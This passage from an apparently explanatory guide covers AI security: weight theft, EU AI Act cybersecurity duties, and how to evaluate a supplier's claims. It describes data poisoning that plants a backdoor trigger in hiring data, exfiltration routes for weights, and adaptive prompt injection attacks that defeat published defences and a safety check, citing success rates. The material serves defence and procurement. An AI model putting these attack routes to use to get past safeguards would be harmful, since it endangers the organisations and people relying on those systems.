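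Guo and Tomlinson give no figures on how many copying attempts such measures catch or how many honest users they affect. The bank should therefore measure the effect on honest users before it switches on a limit, for example by applying the limit to last year's traffic and counting the honest requests it would have blocked.

If the bank keeps its model in-house, most of this work falls away, because outsiders then need a card payment for every query.

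### Weight theft

How much protection the weights file needs depends on who might want it, and companies often describe this with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In a 2024 report called *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND researchers defined five security levels by the attackers that each level should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals who look for easy opportunities.
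- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

The scale is more than two years old, but it has outlasted the systems the researchers had in mind. Google DeepMind, for instance, used it in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how well to protect models with dangerous capabilities. A company's claim to have reached SL3 is its own judgement unless someone independent has tested it. SL3 would be a reasonable aim for the bank, since criminals could profit from studying the fraud model and an employee could sell it to them. It would make little sense for the bank to plan for SL5 for this model alone.

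Guo and Tomlinson consider similar attackers, including industrial spies, states and insiders, but do not use a scale. Their draft, SP 800-239, covers the computers, storage and networks of data centres that train and run AI models. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026. They describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and note a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centre security.

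#### Access

The draft recommends *zero trust*, in which no user, device or program is trusted merely because it is inside the network. Each must keep proving its identity and its right to access. This stops a break-in on an office printer, for example, from turning into access to the model. It may not protect the model if the attacker compromises the server that runs it, so Guo and Tomlinson go too far when they claim that zero trust prevents model theft even if one component is compromised.

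Insiders remain a problem because their access is authorised. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders, since agents can act on their own with permissions the organisation gave them. The bank should therefore give an agent that maintains its servers no more access to the weights than it would give a temporary worker. The draft also calls for human approval of critical actions, such as deploying a new model. The bank could apply the same rule to exporting a weights file.

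Many servers also contain a small separate processor, the *baseboard management controller*, that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked passwords and insecure interfaces among its known weaknesses, and warn that attackers can move from the controller to the main system. A bank that checked only the operating system's permissions would miss this route.

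#### Encryption and confidential computing

The NSA recommends AES-256 for encrypting data in storage and in transit, and this encryption also suits a model's weights file. But an ordinary server still has to decrypt the weights to use them.

*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The processor handles the data in a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. According to Guo and Tomlinson, this keeps the data encrypted and isolated even from the operating system and the people who run the data centre. It would be particularly useful if the bank ran its model on a cloud provider's computers, because the bank would have to rely less on the honesty of the provider's staff.

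Confidential computing does not prevent model extraction, because the scores have to leave the protected area to be of any use. It also does not help if a flaw in the program inside that area reveals the weights. Guo and Tomlinson also describe general weaknesses of shared hardware. For instance, if a graphics processor's memory isn't cleared properly after a task, the next customer may find sensitive data left there. The bank should ask its provider whether the protection covers the graphics processors as well as the main processor.

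#### Limits on outgoing data

A thief inside the network still has to get the file out. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data leaves. The time needed to copy a model is then at least

time = size of the weights file / permitted rate.

Suppose the limit is 10 megabits per second. A large language model with a weights file of 1 terabyte would take

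8,000,000 megabits / 10 megabits per second = 800,000 seconds,

or a little over nine days, which gives the security staff time to notice. The bank's fraud model might be only 50 megabytes. It would be gone in 40 seconds. For a model of that size, the bank would do better to control and log every reading of the file, and to send an alert when anyone other than the scoring service opens it.

A limit at the exit also does not restrict movement within the data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that computer clusters for training AI move extremely large volumes of data internally, whereas security has traditionally focused on traffic going in and out. A thief could hide a copy of the model in this internal traffic and move it to a machine with a less guarded exit. The think tank suggests using overlays to adapt existing standards such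 as SP 800-53 to these clusters.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (draft SP 800-234, 2025) already adapts the catalogue to high-performance computers, which many organisations use to train AI. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on it for AI data centres. An organisation that trains models on its own cluster can use the overlay without waiting for the IR 8605 series.

The draft SP 800-239 does not cover physical security, the supply chain or staff, which NIST intends to address in a related project. But a contractor could steal a disk without using the networks that the draft covers, so the bank's own plan has to include locks, background checks and the handling of old equipment. NSA recommends securely erasing drives before reusing or discarding them. This should include drives that hold last year's models, which may be similar enough to the current one to be worth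 stealing.

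## What European law requires and which standards support it

Unlike the standards, the EU AI Act is binding law. It requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to protect them against attacks. A *provider* is, roughly, whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The bank's fraud model is probably outside these rules, because Annex III's entry on creditworthiness exempts the detection of financial fraud.

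### What Article 15 requires

High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, the fifth paragraph deals with cybersecurity. It first requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It then requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Finally, those solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

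- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training
- evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives a similar but shorter list as a recommendation, whereas this one is part of a legal requirement.

The general duty of resilience in Article 15 covers attacks that plant instructions in a document to change a system's output, although the article does not name prompt injection. The article covers weight theft less clearly, because copying a weights file does not alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The duty to prevent such theft has to rest on the words "confidentiality attacks", which the article does not define. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also a poor description of an employee of the provider, but the list of attacks applies whoever the attacker is.

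### How far "where appropriate" goes

The words "where appropriate" qualify only the list of attacks, so the general duty of resilience still applies. A provider can omit measures against an attack that does not apply to its system. For example, an expert system with hand-written rules has no training data to poison. A company that buys training data from unknown suppliers has a much weaker case for omitting checks on that data to save money.

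It is less clear whether a provider needs all five types of measure against each relevant attack. A provider might screen its data to prevent poisoning but have no plan for removing a backdoor it discovers later. It could argue that prevention was enough in its circumstances, and an authority could reasonably disagree.

Lawyers at Lewis Silkin saw an element of proportionality in the paragraph as early as April 2024. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting safeguards, including cybersecurity measures, to how severe and uncertain the risk is. On this view, a system that screens two million applicants a year needs more protection than one that sorts applications for a single small firm. What counts as appropriate can also change, because Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art.

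### What the provider must be able to show

The provider bears most of the burden of proof. Before selling a system, it must prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years and give an authority the necessary evidence if it makes a reasoned request. A provider that left out measures against poisoning should therefore have a written reason.

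Unlike ETSI EN 304 223, Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The tests must show that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. Each provider chooses its own pass mark, which must suit the system's purpose.

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and that customers can expect, so a general claim such as "industry-leading security" would not be enough. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect this level.

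Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a German research institute's list of suggested evidence, includes penetration tests, vulnerability scans and robustness reports. It lists whether the protection is strong and appropriate as a separate item that needs judgement in context. This distinction is sensible, because a company's servers could pass a penetration test while its training set contained hundreds of false records.

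### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready:

- 2 December 2027 is the date for the uses in Annex III. The National Law Review mentions employment, education and credit assessment among them.
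- 2 August 2028 is the date for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Machinery now follows a separate route, with matching requirements due by the same date.

The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may continue to sell the same type and model under the old rules, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A customer could therefore buy a system in 2029 that does not have to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Providers and authorities may well disagree about whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

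### How a standard gives a presumption of compliance

A harmonised standard would spare a provider much of the argument about what is appropriate. CEN and CENELEC, the two EU-recognised standards bodies besides ETSI, are preparing standards for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. A standard has to go through several steps before it has the desired legal effect:

1. The European Commission requests a standard for particular legal requirements.
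2. The committee writes a draft and submits it to an *enquiry*, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties can comment.
3. The national members normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A provider applies the standard, and the law presumes that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers.

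Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, but the lack of one can affect who checks the system. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses the system's conformity itself, with or without such a standard. For biometric systems, it can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must involve a *notified body*, an assessor that a national authority has designated.

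The Commission may adopt *common specifications* if harmonised standards are late or inadequate and none is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of compliance. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than a harmonised standard. A certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also give a presumption of compliance, but only if the scheme's reference is in the Official Journal and only for the requirements the certificate or statement covers.

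### What the European draft on AI cybersecurity contains

The draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements is prEN 18282, dated May 2026. It covers attacks on AI systems and leaves ordinary server and network security to other standards. It is meant to be used with other harmonised standards because it does not cover Article 15's accuracy requirements.

Under clauses 6 to 9, a provider works out the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Clause 10 closely follows the wording of Article 15. For each of the five problems that Article 15 lists, the clause has separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling (limiting the consequences of an attack over time), 25 in all. This layout favours the stricter reading of Article 15, in which a provider must at least consider all five types of measure for each attack.

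The draft's definition of confidentiality attacks includes membership inference, model inversion and model extraction. Its definition of data poisoning covers data that a model retrieves while in use. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and part of clause 10 addresses threats to generative AI.

Theft of model weights still fits poorly within the draft's description of confidentiality attacks. According to a note in the draft, these attacks exploit a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, but a thief can copy the weights file without using any of them. A provider would need an ordinary security standard to address this kind of theft.

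Clause 11 covers testing for resistance to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, as well as assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and tests that combine several attacks. According to the scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. But the part on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, so it is unlikely to give a separate pass mark for each attack. The introduction allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider can justify them in its technical documentation.

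DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft for at least €149.80 and says the enquiry ended on 15 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC had apparently not announced a result by late November 2026. Until the Commission cites a final version, following the draft gives a provider no presumption of compliance.

The two bodies may save time at the third step. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments left for the next version. They described this measure as exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry remains open to all interested parties. If they use the shortcut for prEN 18282, a fault found during the enquiry could remain in the first edition.

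Providers will use these standards to interpret a vague law, so it matters how the committee reaches its decisions. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

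An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity, because the standard must first be cited in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 has already been adopted as a European standard, but adoption is only the fourth step towards citation.

Even if ISO/IEC 42001 were cited under the AI Act, it would help little with Article 15, because the standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, while the article concerns how well a particular system resists attack. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 also covers risks to the company's own business.

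For the management duties, the European committee is preparing a separate standard, prEN 18286, instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Its title describes it as a quality management system "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". An earlier catalogue entry gave January 2027 as the planned publication date. prEN 18282 mentions an AI management system only in an informative annex of recommended organisational controls.

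The certificate can still be useful as supporting evidence. Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for data management, testing and monitoring, and a company with a certified management system will already have some of these. But an authority would need to see how they apply to the system in question.

### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements (hardware and software). If a manufacturer's product and processes meet that law's essential cybersecurity requirements, the AI Act treats the product as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 without separate proof.

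This rule comes from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Omnibus added a reference to it in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make the connection easier to see. The Omnibus explains that the rule applies only in so far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements, a limit that readers could miss if they read only the new paragraph. A declaration based only on encrypted storage and secure software updates would only weakly support a claim about poisoned training data. The manufacturer must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

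### General-purpose models and weight theft

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty covers weight theft much more clearly than Article 15 does. It has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

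The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised access. They must set a security goal that, much like RAND's levels, identifies the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Measures for unreleased weights include encrypting them and keeping a register of all copies. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

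Signing the Code is voluntary and has less legal effect than applying a harmonised standard. The Omnibus states that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A harmonised standard for these models could give the presumption, but prEN 18282 covers AI systems under Article 15, not models under Article 55.

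### A recruitment model with poisoned data

Suppose a software company starts selling a model in January 2028 that ranks job applications for employers in the EU. It trained the model on 500,000 past applications from a recruitment agency, each with the label "hired" or "rejected". Someone had broken into the agency's database and added 400 false applications. They all mention a training course that does not exist, and all have the label "hired". An applicant who claims to have taken the course will therefore rank near the top. (The figures are invented.)

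The system is high-risk because it is used in recruitment, and the company started selling it too late to qualify for the more lenient treatment of older systems. Article 15 covers the attack most directly. It requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", and that qualifier would hardly excuse having none here, because the agency's data came from outside the company.

Article 10, on data quality, also applies. It requires suitable practices for recording where the data came from and cleaning it, and datasets that are as free of errors as possible. But most of its specific checks concern bias and suitability and could easily miss the invented course.

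The company remains responsible even though the break-in happened at the agency. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools, services and components about the information and help it needs. That list does not explicitly include datasets, so the company's contract with the agency should cover the origin of the applications and access to the agency's records.

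In this example, no harmonised standard is available for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so the company has to explain its own approach. The table, based on Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, shows the main evidence it would need.

| Evidence | Article | What it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | 10 | Where each batch of applications came from, who labelled it, and how the company cleaned it |
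| Means of compliance | 17 | The documents that the company used in place of a harmonised standard, such as ISO/IEC 27090, and how they meet each legal requirement |
| Technical documentation | 11 | The measures against poisoning, including a way to remove a backdoor after release |
| Test results | 9 | The attacks tried, the threshold set beforehand, and the outcome |
| Instructions for use | 13 | The level of cybersecurity that employers can expect, and what could reduce it |
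| Declaration of conformity | 47 | The company's own statement that the system complies |

For the test, the company could add false applications with a different invented course to a copy of its data, run its usual screening, and train a model on what is left. Testers would then add this course to weak applications and count how many reach the shortlist. If the true success rate is *p* and none of *n* attempts succeeds, the probability of that result is

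(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the company's threshold is 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%. It then needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299.

With 299 independent attempts and no successes, it meets its threshold. The result applies only to this model and this way of hiding a backdoor, and the company should describe the test precisely enough for an authority to see this limit.

The company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no notified body has to examine any of this before the sale. If the company later retrains the model, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes it planned and documented in the original one. Repeating the poisoning test after each retraining would help it show that the system remains resilient throughout its life cycle, as Article 15 requires.

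If the company discovers the false applications after release and concludes that the system no longer complies with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the employers. Failing to comply can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq.

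## Checking a supplier's claim that its AI is secure

An organisation that buys AI has to judge someone else's security work, mostly from documents. A sensible review asks five questions in this order:

1. What do the supplier's certificates cover?
2. Which attacks appear in its risk assessment?
3. Which controls answer those attacks?
4. What tests did the supplier run?
5. What happens after a model update?

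Checking in this order saves time because an early gap usually explains later ones. If the supplier never considered an attack, it probably has no control against it and no test for it.

Suppose the bank is considering two products from a fictional supplier. One is a fraud model that scores payments through an API and learns every month from the payments of all the supplier's customers. The other is an assistant that reads emails from the bank's customers, looks up their accounts and sends replies. It runs on a language model that the supplier rents from a larger AI developer. In its brochure, the supplier promises "independently certified AI security" and says the assistant withstood all 100 attacks in a test. It also provides certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

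### What the certificates cover

The bank compares the scope statement on each certificate with what it wants to buy. The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the hosting of the fraud-scoring platform, and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the development and provision of the fraud model. Neither covers the assistant, which the supplier launched later, so the certificates don't support the brochure's promise for that product.

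Even for the fraud model, the certificates cover only how the supplier manages its work. They are still useful because each one leads to other documents. The bank should ask for the Statement of Applicability, check that its version matches the one on the certificate, and check whether the certification body is accredited. It should also ask where the work happens. If a subsidiary outside the scope trains the model, the auditors may never have examined how the training data is handled.

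Some suppliers treat these documents as confidential. The bank can offer to read them under a confidentiality agreement. A refusal doesn't prove that the supplier's security is poor, but it leaves the bank with little evidence beyond the supplier's own marketing.

### Which attacks the supplier considered

The supplier's risk assessment for the fraud model lists data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. These are the three examples in the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, so someone may have copied them without thinking much about fraud. Evasion is missing, although criminals with stolen cards are more likely to try it than any of the three.

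If the supplier lists "model stealing", the bank should ask whether that means model extraction, weight theft or both. For every attack on the list, the bank should also ask how and when the supplier rated it, and which manager accepted the remaining risk.

The certified risk assessment has no entry for the assistant. The supplier's internal memo about the assistant does name prompt injection. That is better than nothing, but no outside auditor has checked whether anyone acted on the memo.

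### The AI Controls Matrix as a second list

To find controls that the supplier has overlooked, the bank needs a list that the supplier did not write. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, publishes one called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, which CSA had released by late June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a questionnaire of 320 questions (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the accompanying assessment and audit materials matter as much as the extra controls.

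One domain, with 13 controls, is about the security of the model itself. Among other things, it covers model poisoning, unauthorised access, prompt injection (which ISO/IEC 42001 does not name) and the protection of weights, including from theft (which NIST's taxonomy leaves out).

CSA has also compared each control in the matrix with other documents. "No gap" means the other document covers the control, "partial gap" means it covers some of it, and "full gap" means it has no equivalent.

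| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank would start with the 102 controls that have a partial or full gap. CSA's spreadsheet sorts controls by threat, life-cycle stage and who is responsible for them, so the bank can ignore those that don't concern its purchase. For each remaining control, the bank would ask what the supplier does and what evidence the supplier has.

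The other 145 controls also need some checking. A "no gap" rating comes from comparing two texts, and the supplier may have excluded the matching ISO/IEC 42001 control in its Statement of Applicability. A count of 145 is also surprisingly high for a standard that prescribes so little about security. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) mentions that the first version of the mapping came with references to ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion, ISO/IEC 27002. A bank that relies on a "no gap" rating should look up which clause CSA based it on.

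The percentages are a poor guide to which document is better. CSA says NIST's framework has 110 full gaps because it is about managing risk and leaves matters such as data centre security to SP 800-53. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, has 104 full gaps, but Bregkou attributes 97 of them to a decision to leave general IT security to other standards. The other seven are more relevant to the bank and include a control specifically against prompt injection (AIS-15), one on rehearsing the response to AI incidents (SEF-04), and one on saving model files in a secure format (MDS-13).

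Suppliers can publish their answers to CSA's questionnaire in its STAR registry. Level 1 is a self-assessment, while Level 2 requires a third-party audit. A supplier that mentions "STAR for AI" without giving the level hasn't said whether a third party audited it.

### The completed table

After two rounds of questions, the bank can fill in a table with a row for each of the seven attacks. The prompt injection row is about the assistant, and the other six are about the fraud model.

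| Attack | Named | Control in place | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | Partly: a limit on declined payments per card | No |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes: screening of new records and comparison with an older model | No: only the error rate on ordinary payments |
| Model extraction | Yes, as "model stealing" | Yes: a query limit for each account | Partly: staff checked that the limit works, but nobody tried to build a copy |
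| Weight theft | Yes, as "model stealing" | Yes: encryption and access rights | Yes: an outside firm tried to break into the servers in March |
| Membership inference | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt injection | Only in the internal memo | Yes: a filter on incoming emails | Yes: 100 attacks from a published list, none successful |

Mismatches between the three columns can be informative. The supplier has a partial control against evasion, the limit on declined payments, but never named the attack. It introduced the limit for another reason, so an engineer could remove it without knowing that it protects the model. The supplier did name model inversion but has no control against it. This may be fine if a manager accepted the risk for good reasons, and the bank should ask to see those reasons.

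Weight theft, the attack closest to ordinary IT security, is the only one with a plain "yes" in all three columns of the table. One would expect this from a company with a well-run ISO/IEC 27001 system. The supplier has no certificate for prompt injection, but it tested that attack more directly than most of the attacks on its certified product.

### How to read an attack test

The result "none of 100 attacks succeeded" means little until the bank knows what the attacker could see, how many tries the attacker had and whether anyone adapted the attacks to the defence.

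*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access: white-box access, black-box access that also reveals scores or probabilities, and black-box access to the final output alone. For the fraud model, a criminal at a shop's till sees only the final output, while a dishonest customer of the API can see exact scores. A test that gives the attacker only the final output would therefore not cover the dishonest customer.

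How much the attacker knows about the defence also matters. Against one prompt injection defence, the team's success rate was 76% without knowing how it worked and 95% with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but not nearly enough to rely on.

Security test results can look very different depending on whether testers count successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report describing the model and its test results, Anthropic reports a test on programming tasks in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A supplier could describe the same test as "over 99% resistant" or "broken in a third of scenarios". The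 second figure is more relevant when a criminal can keep sending emails.

*Adaptation.* A fixed list contains attacks that worked on some earlier system, and the developers of a defence may have used the same list, or a similar one, to build it. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence, sees which attacks fail and changes them. The supplier's 100 attacks came from a published list, so its test was not adaptive.

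### What zero successes in 100 tries can mean

As in the poisoning test for the recruitment model, assume that the tries are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability *p*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with 100 failures, the bank sets the probability of that result to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

So the supplier's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, the 95% upper bound. When none of *n* tries succeeds, this bound is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 tries without a success would lower it to about 0.3%.

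A rate of 3% may sound low, but a criminal can send more than one email. The probability that at least one of 50 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78,

or about 78%. The true rate could of course be far below 3%, or even zero. The test simply can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the bank should not pay for more certainty than 100 tries can give.

Real attack attempts are often not independent. Some scenarios withstand nearly every attempt and others fail after a few, so success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with published results for three models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the oldest of the three, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic.

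| Model | One try | Several tries | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 tries | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 tries | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 tries | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 tries | 3% |

Dependence between attacks can also make a clean result look better than it is. If the supplier's 100 attacks were all variations on one trick, they amount to little more than a single try, and the 3% bound applies only to that trick. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same problem with successful attacks. A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and a long list of its successes may be one attack repeated. The bank should ask how many different kinds of attack the 100 tries included.

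The bound can be very misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming tool. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If those 720 tries were independent, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this target, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. Both results can be correct, because the bound holds only for attacks like those in the test.

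Similarly, the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that observing no failures in the company's own tests for unwanted behaviour does not establish reliability across settings.

### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

Rehberger's result fits a broader pattern. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

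Two of the defences added instructions to help the language model keep to the user's task. In the team's tests, a standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence trained the model on examples of attacks. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adapted attack reached 96%. The team also tested four filters that look for malicious text, much like the supplier's filter on incoming emails. The most resistant filter let through 71% of the adapted attacks.

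The more than 500 participants in an online competition did even better than the automated methods. Together they broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. A supplier that has used only an automated tool may therefore have missed weaknesses that a skilled person would find.

These percentages don't transfer directly to the supplier. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates are not comparable with each other. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the study does undermine the supplier's main evidence, because defences with equally impressive results on fixed lists turned out to be weak.

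The technology company Cisco ran a larger but simpler comparison, testing 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker reacted to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates for GPT-5.4 of 2.7% with single messages and 24.7% with conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Conversations did not always help the attacker, as attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded with 64.9% of single messages but only 30.9% of conversations. A ranking of models based on single messages can therefore be wrong for conversations.

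These models are no longer the newest. The study also included requests for content such as hate speech, where the user is the attacker, so it is a better guide to the security of a public chatbot than of an assistant that receives malicious emails.

### Published rates for current models

The supplier might reply that its assistant runs on one of the latest models, which are much harder to fool. This is partly true. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, Anthropic measured an attack success rate within 15 tries of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rates for other companies' models ranged from 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's less robust models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better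 on every prompt injection test it includes.

Anthropic competes with the other companies in this comparison. It built the benchmark with several partners, including the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and tested its own models without extra safeguards, which the other models may have had. But the benchmark uses 1,130 fixed attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting attacks to Opus 5.

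The measured success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varies a great deal with the test. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by OpenAI, succeed in only 0.05% of attempts. In Anthropic's comparison, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. The lower figure is partly due to OpenAI training its models on GPT-Red's attacks. Anthropic's benchmark also used indirect attacks, which seem to be harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same difference between direct and indirect attacks in OpenAI's own results.

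OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The bank's assistant faces indirect attacks, for which the model's failure rate was 2.87%, close to the 3% in the calculation above. If that rate held and each try were independent, at least one of 50 malicious emails would probably work.

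The setting in which a model is used can affect its security more than the choice of model. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in Anthropic's programming test and 29.7% in its web browsing test, though the tests used different attackers, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for the older Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

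With Anthropic's strongest set of additional safeguards switched on, none of the attacks in the browsing test succeeded against Mythos 5. The bank's supplier would have to show that it uses comparable safeguards, because a rented model may not come with all those its developer tested. The supplier also has to test the finished assistant, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. None of these figures applies to the fraud model, which is not a language model.

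### NIST's argument against one-off tests

If a new attack can always turn up, a single test before purchase is not enough. On 9 June 2026, NIST described a mathematical proof that it says supports this conclusion. The proof, by Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) treats prompts as strings of characters. He assumes an organisation has a policy on which prompts to block and enforces it with a finite set of checks, such as filters and classifiers. He considers only attacks through a language-model system's ordinary prompt interface. In the ideal version of the argument, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited.

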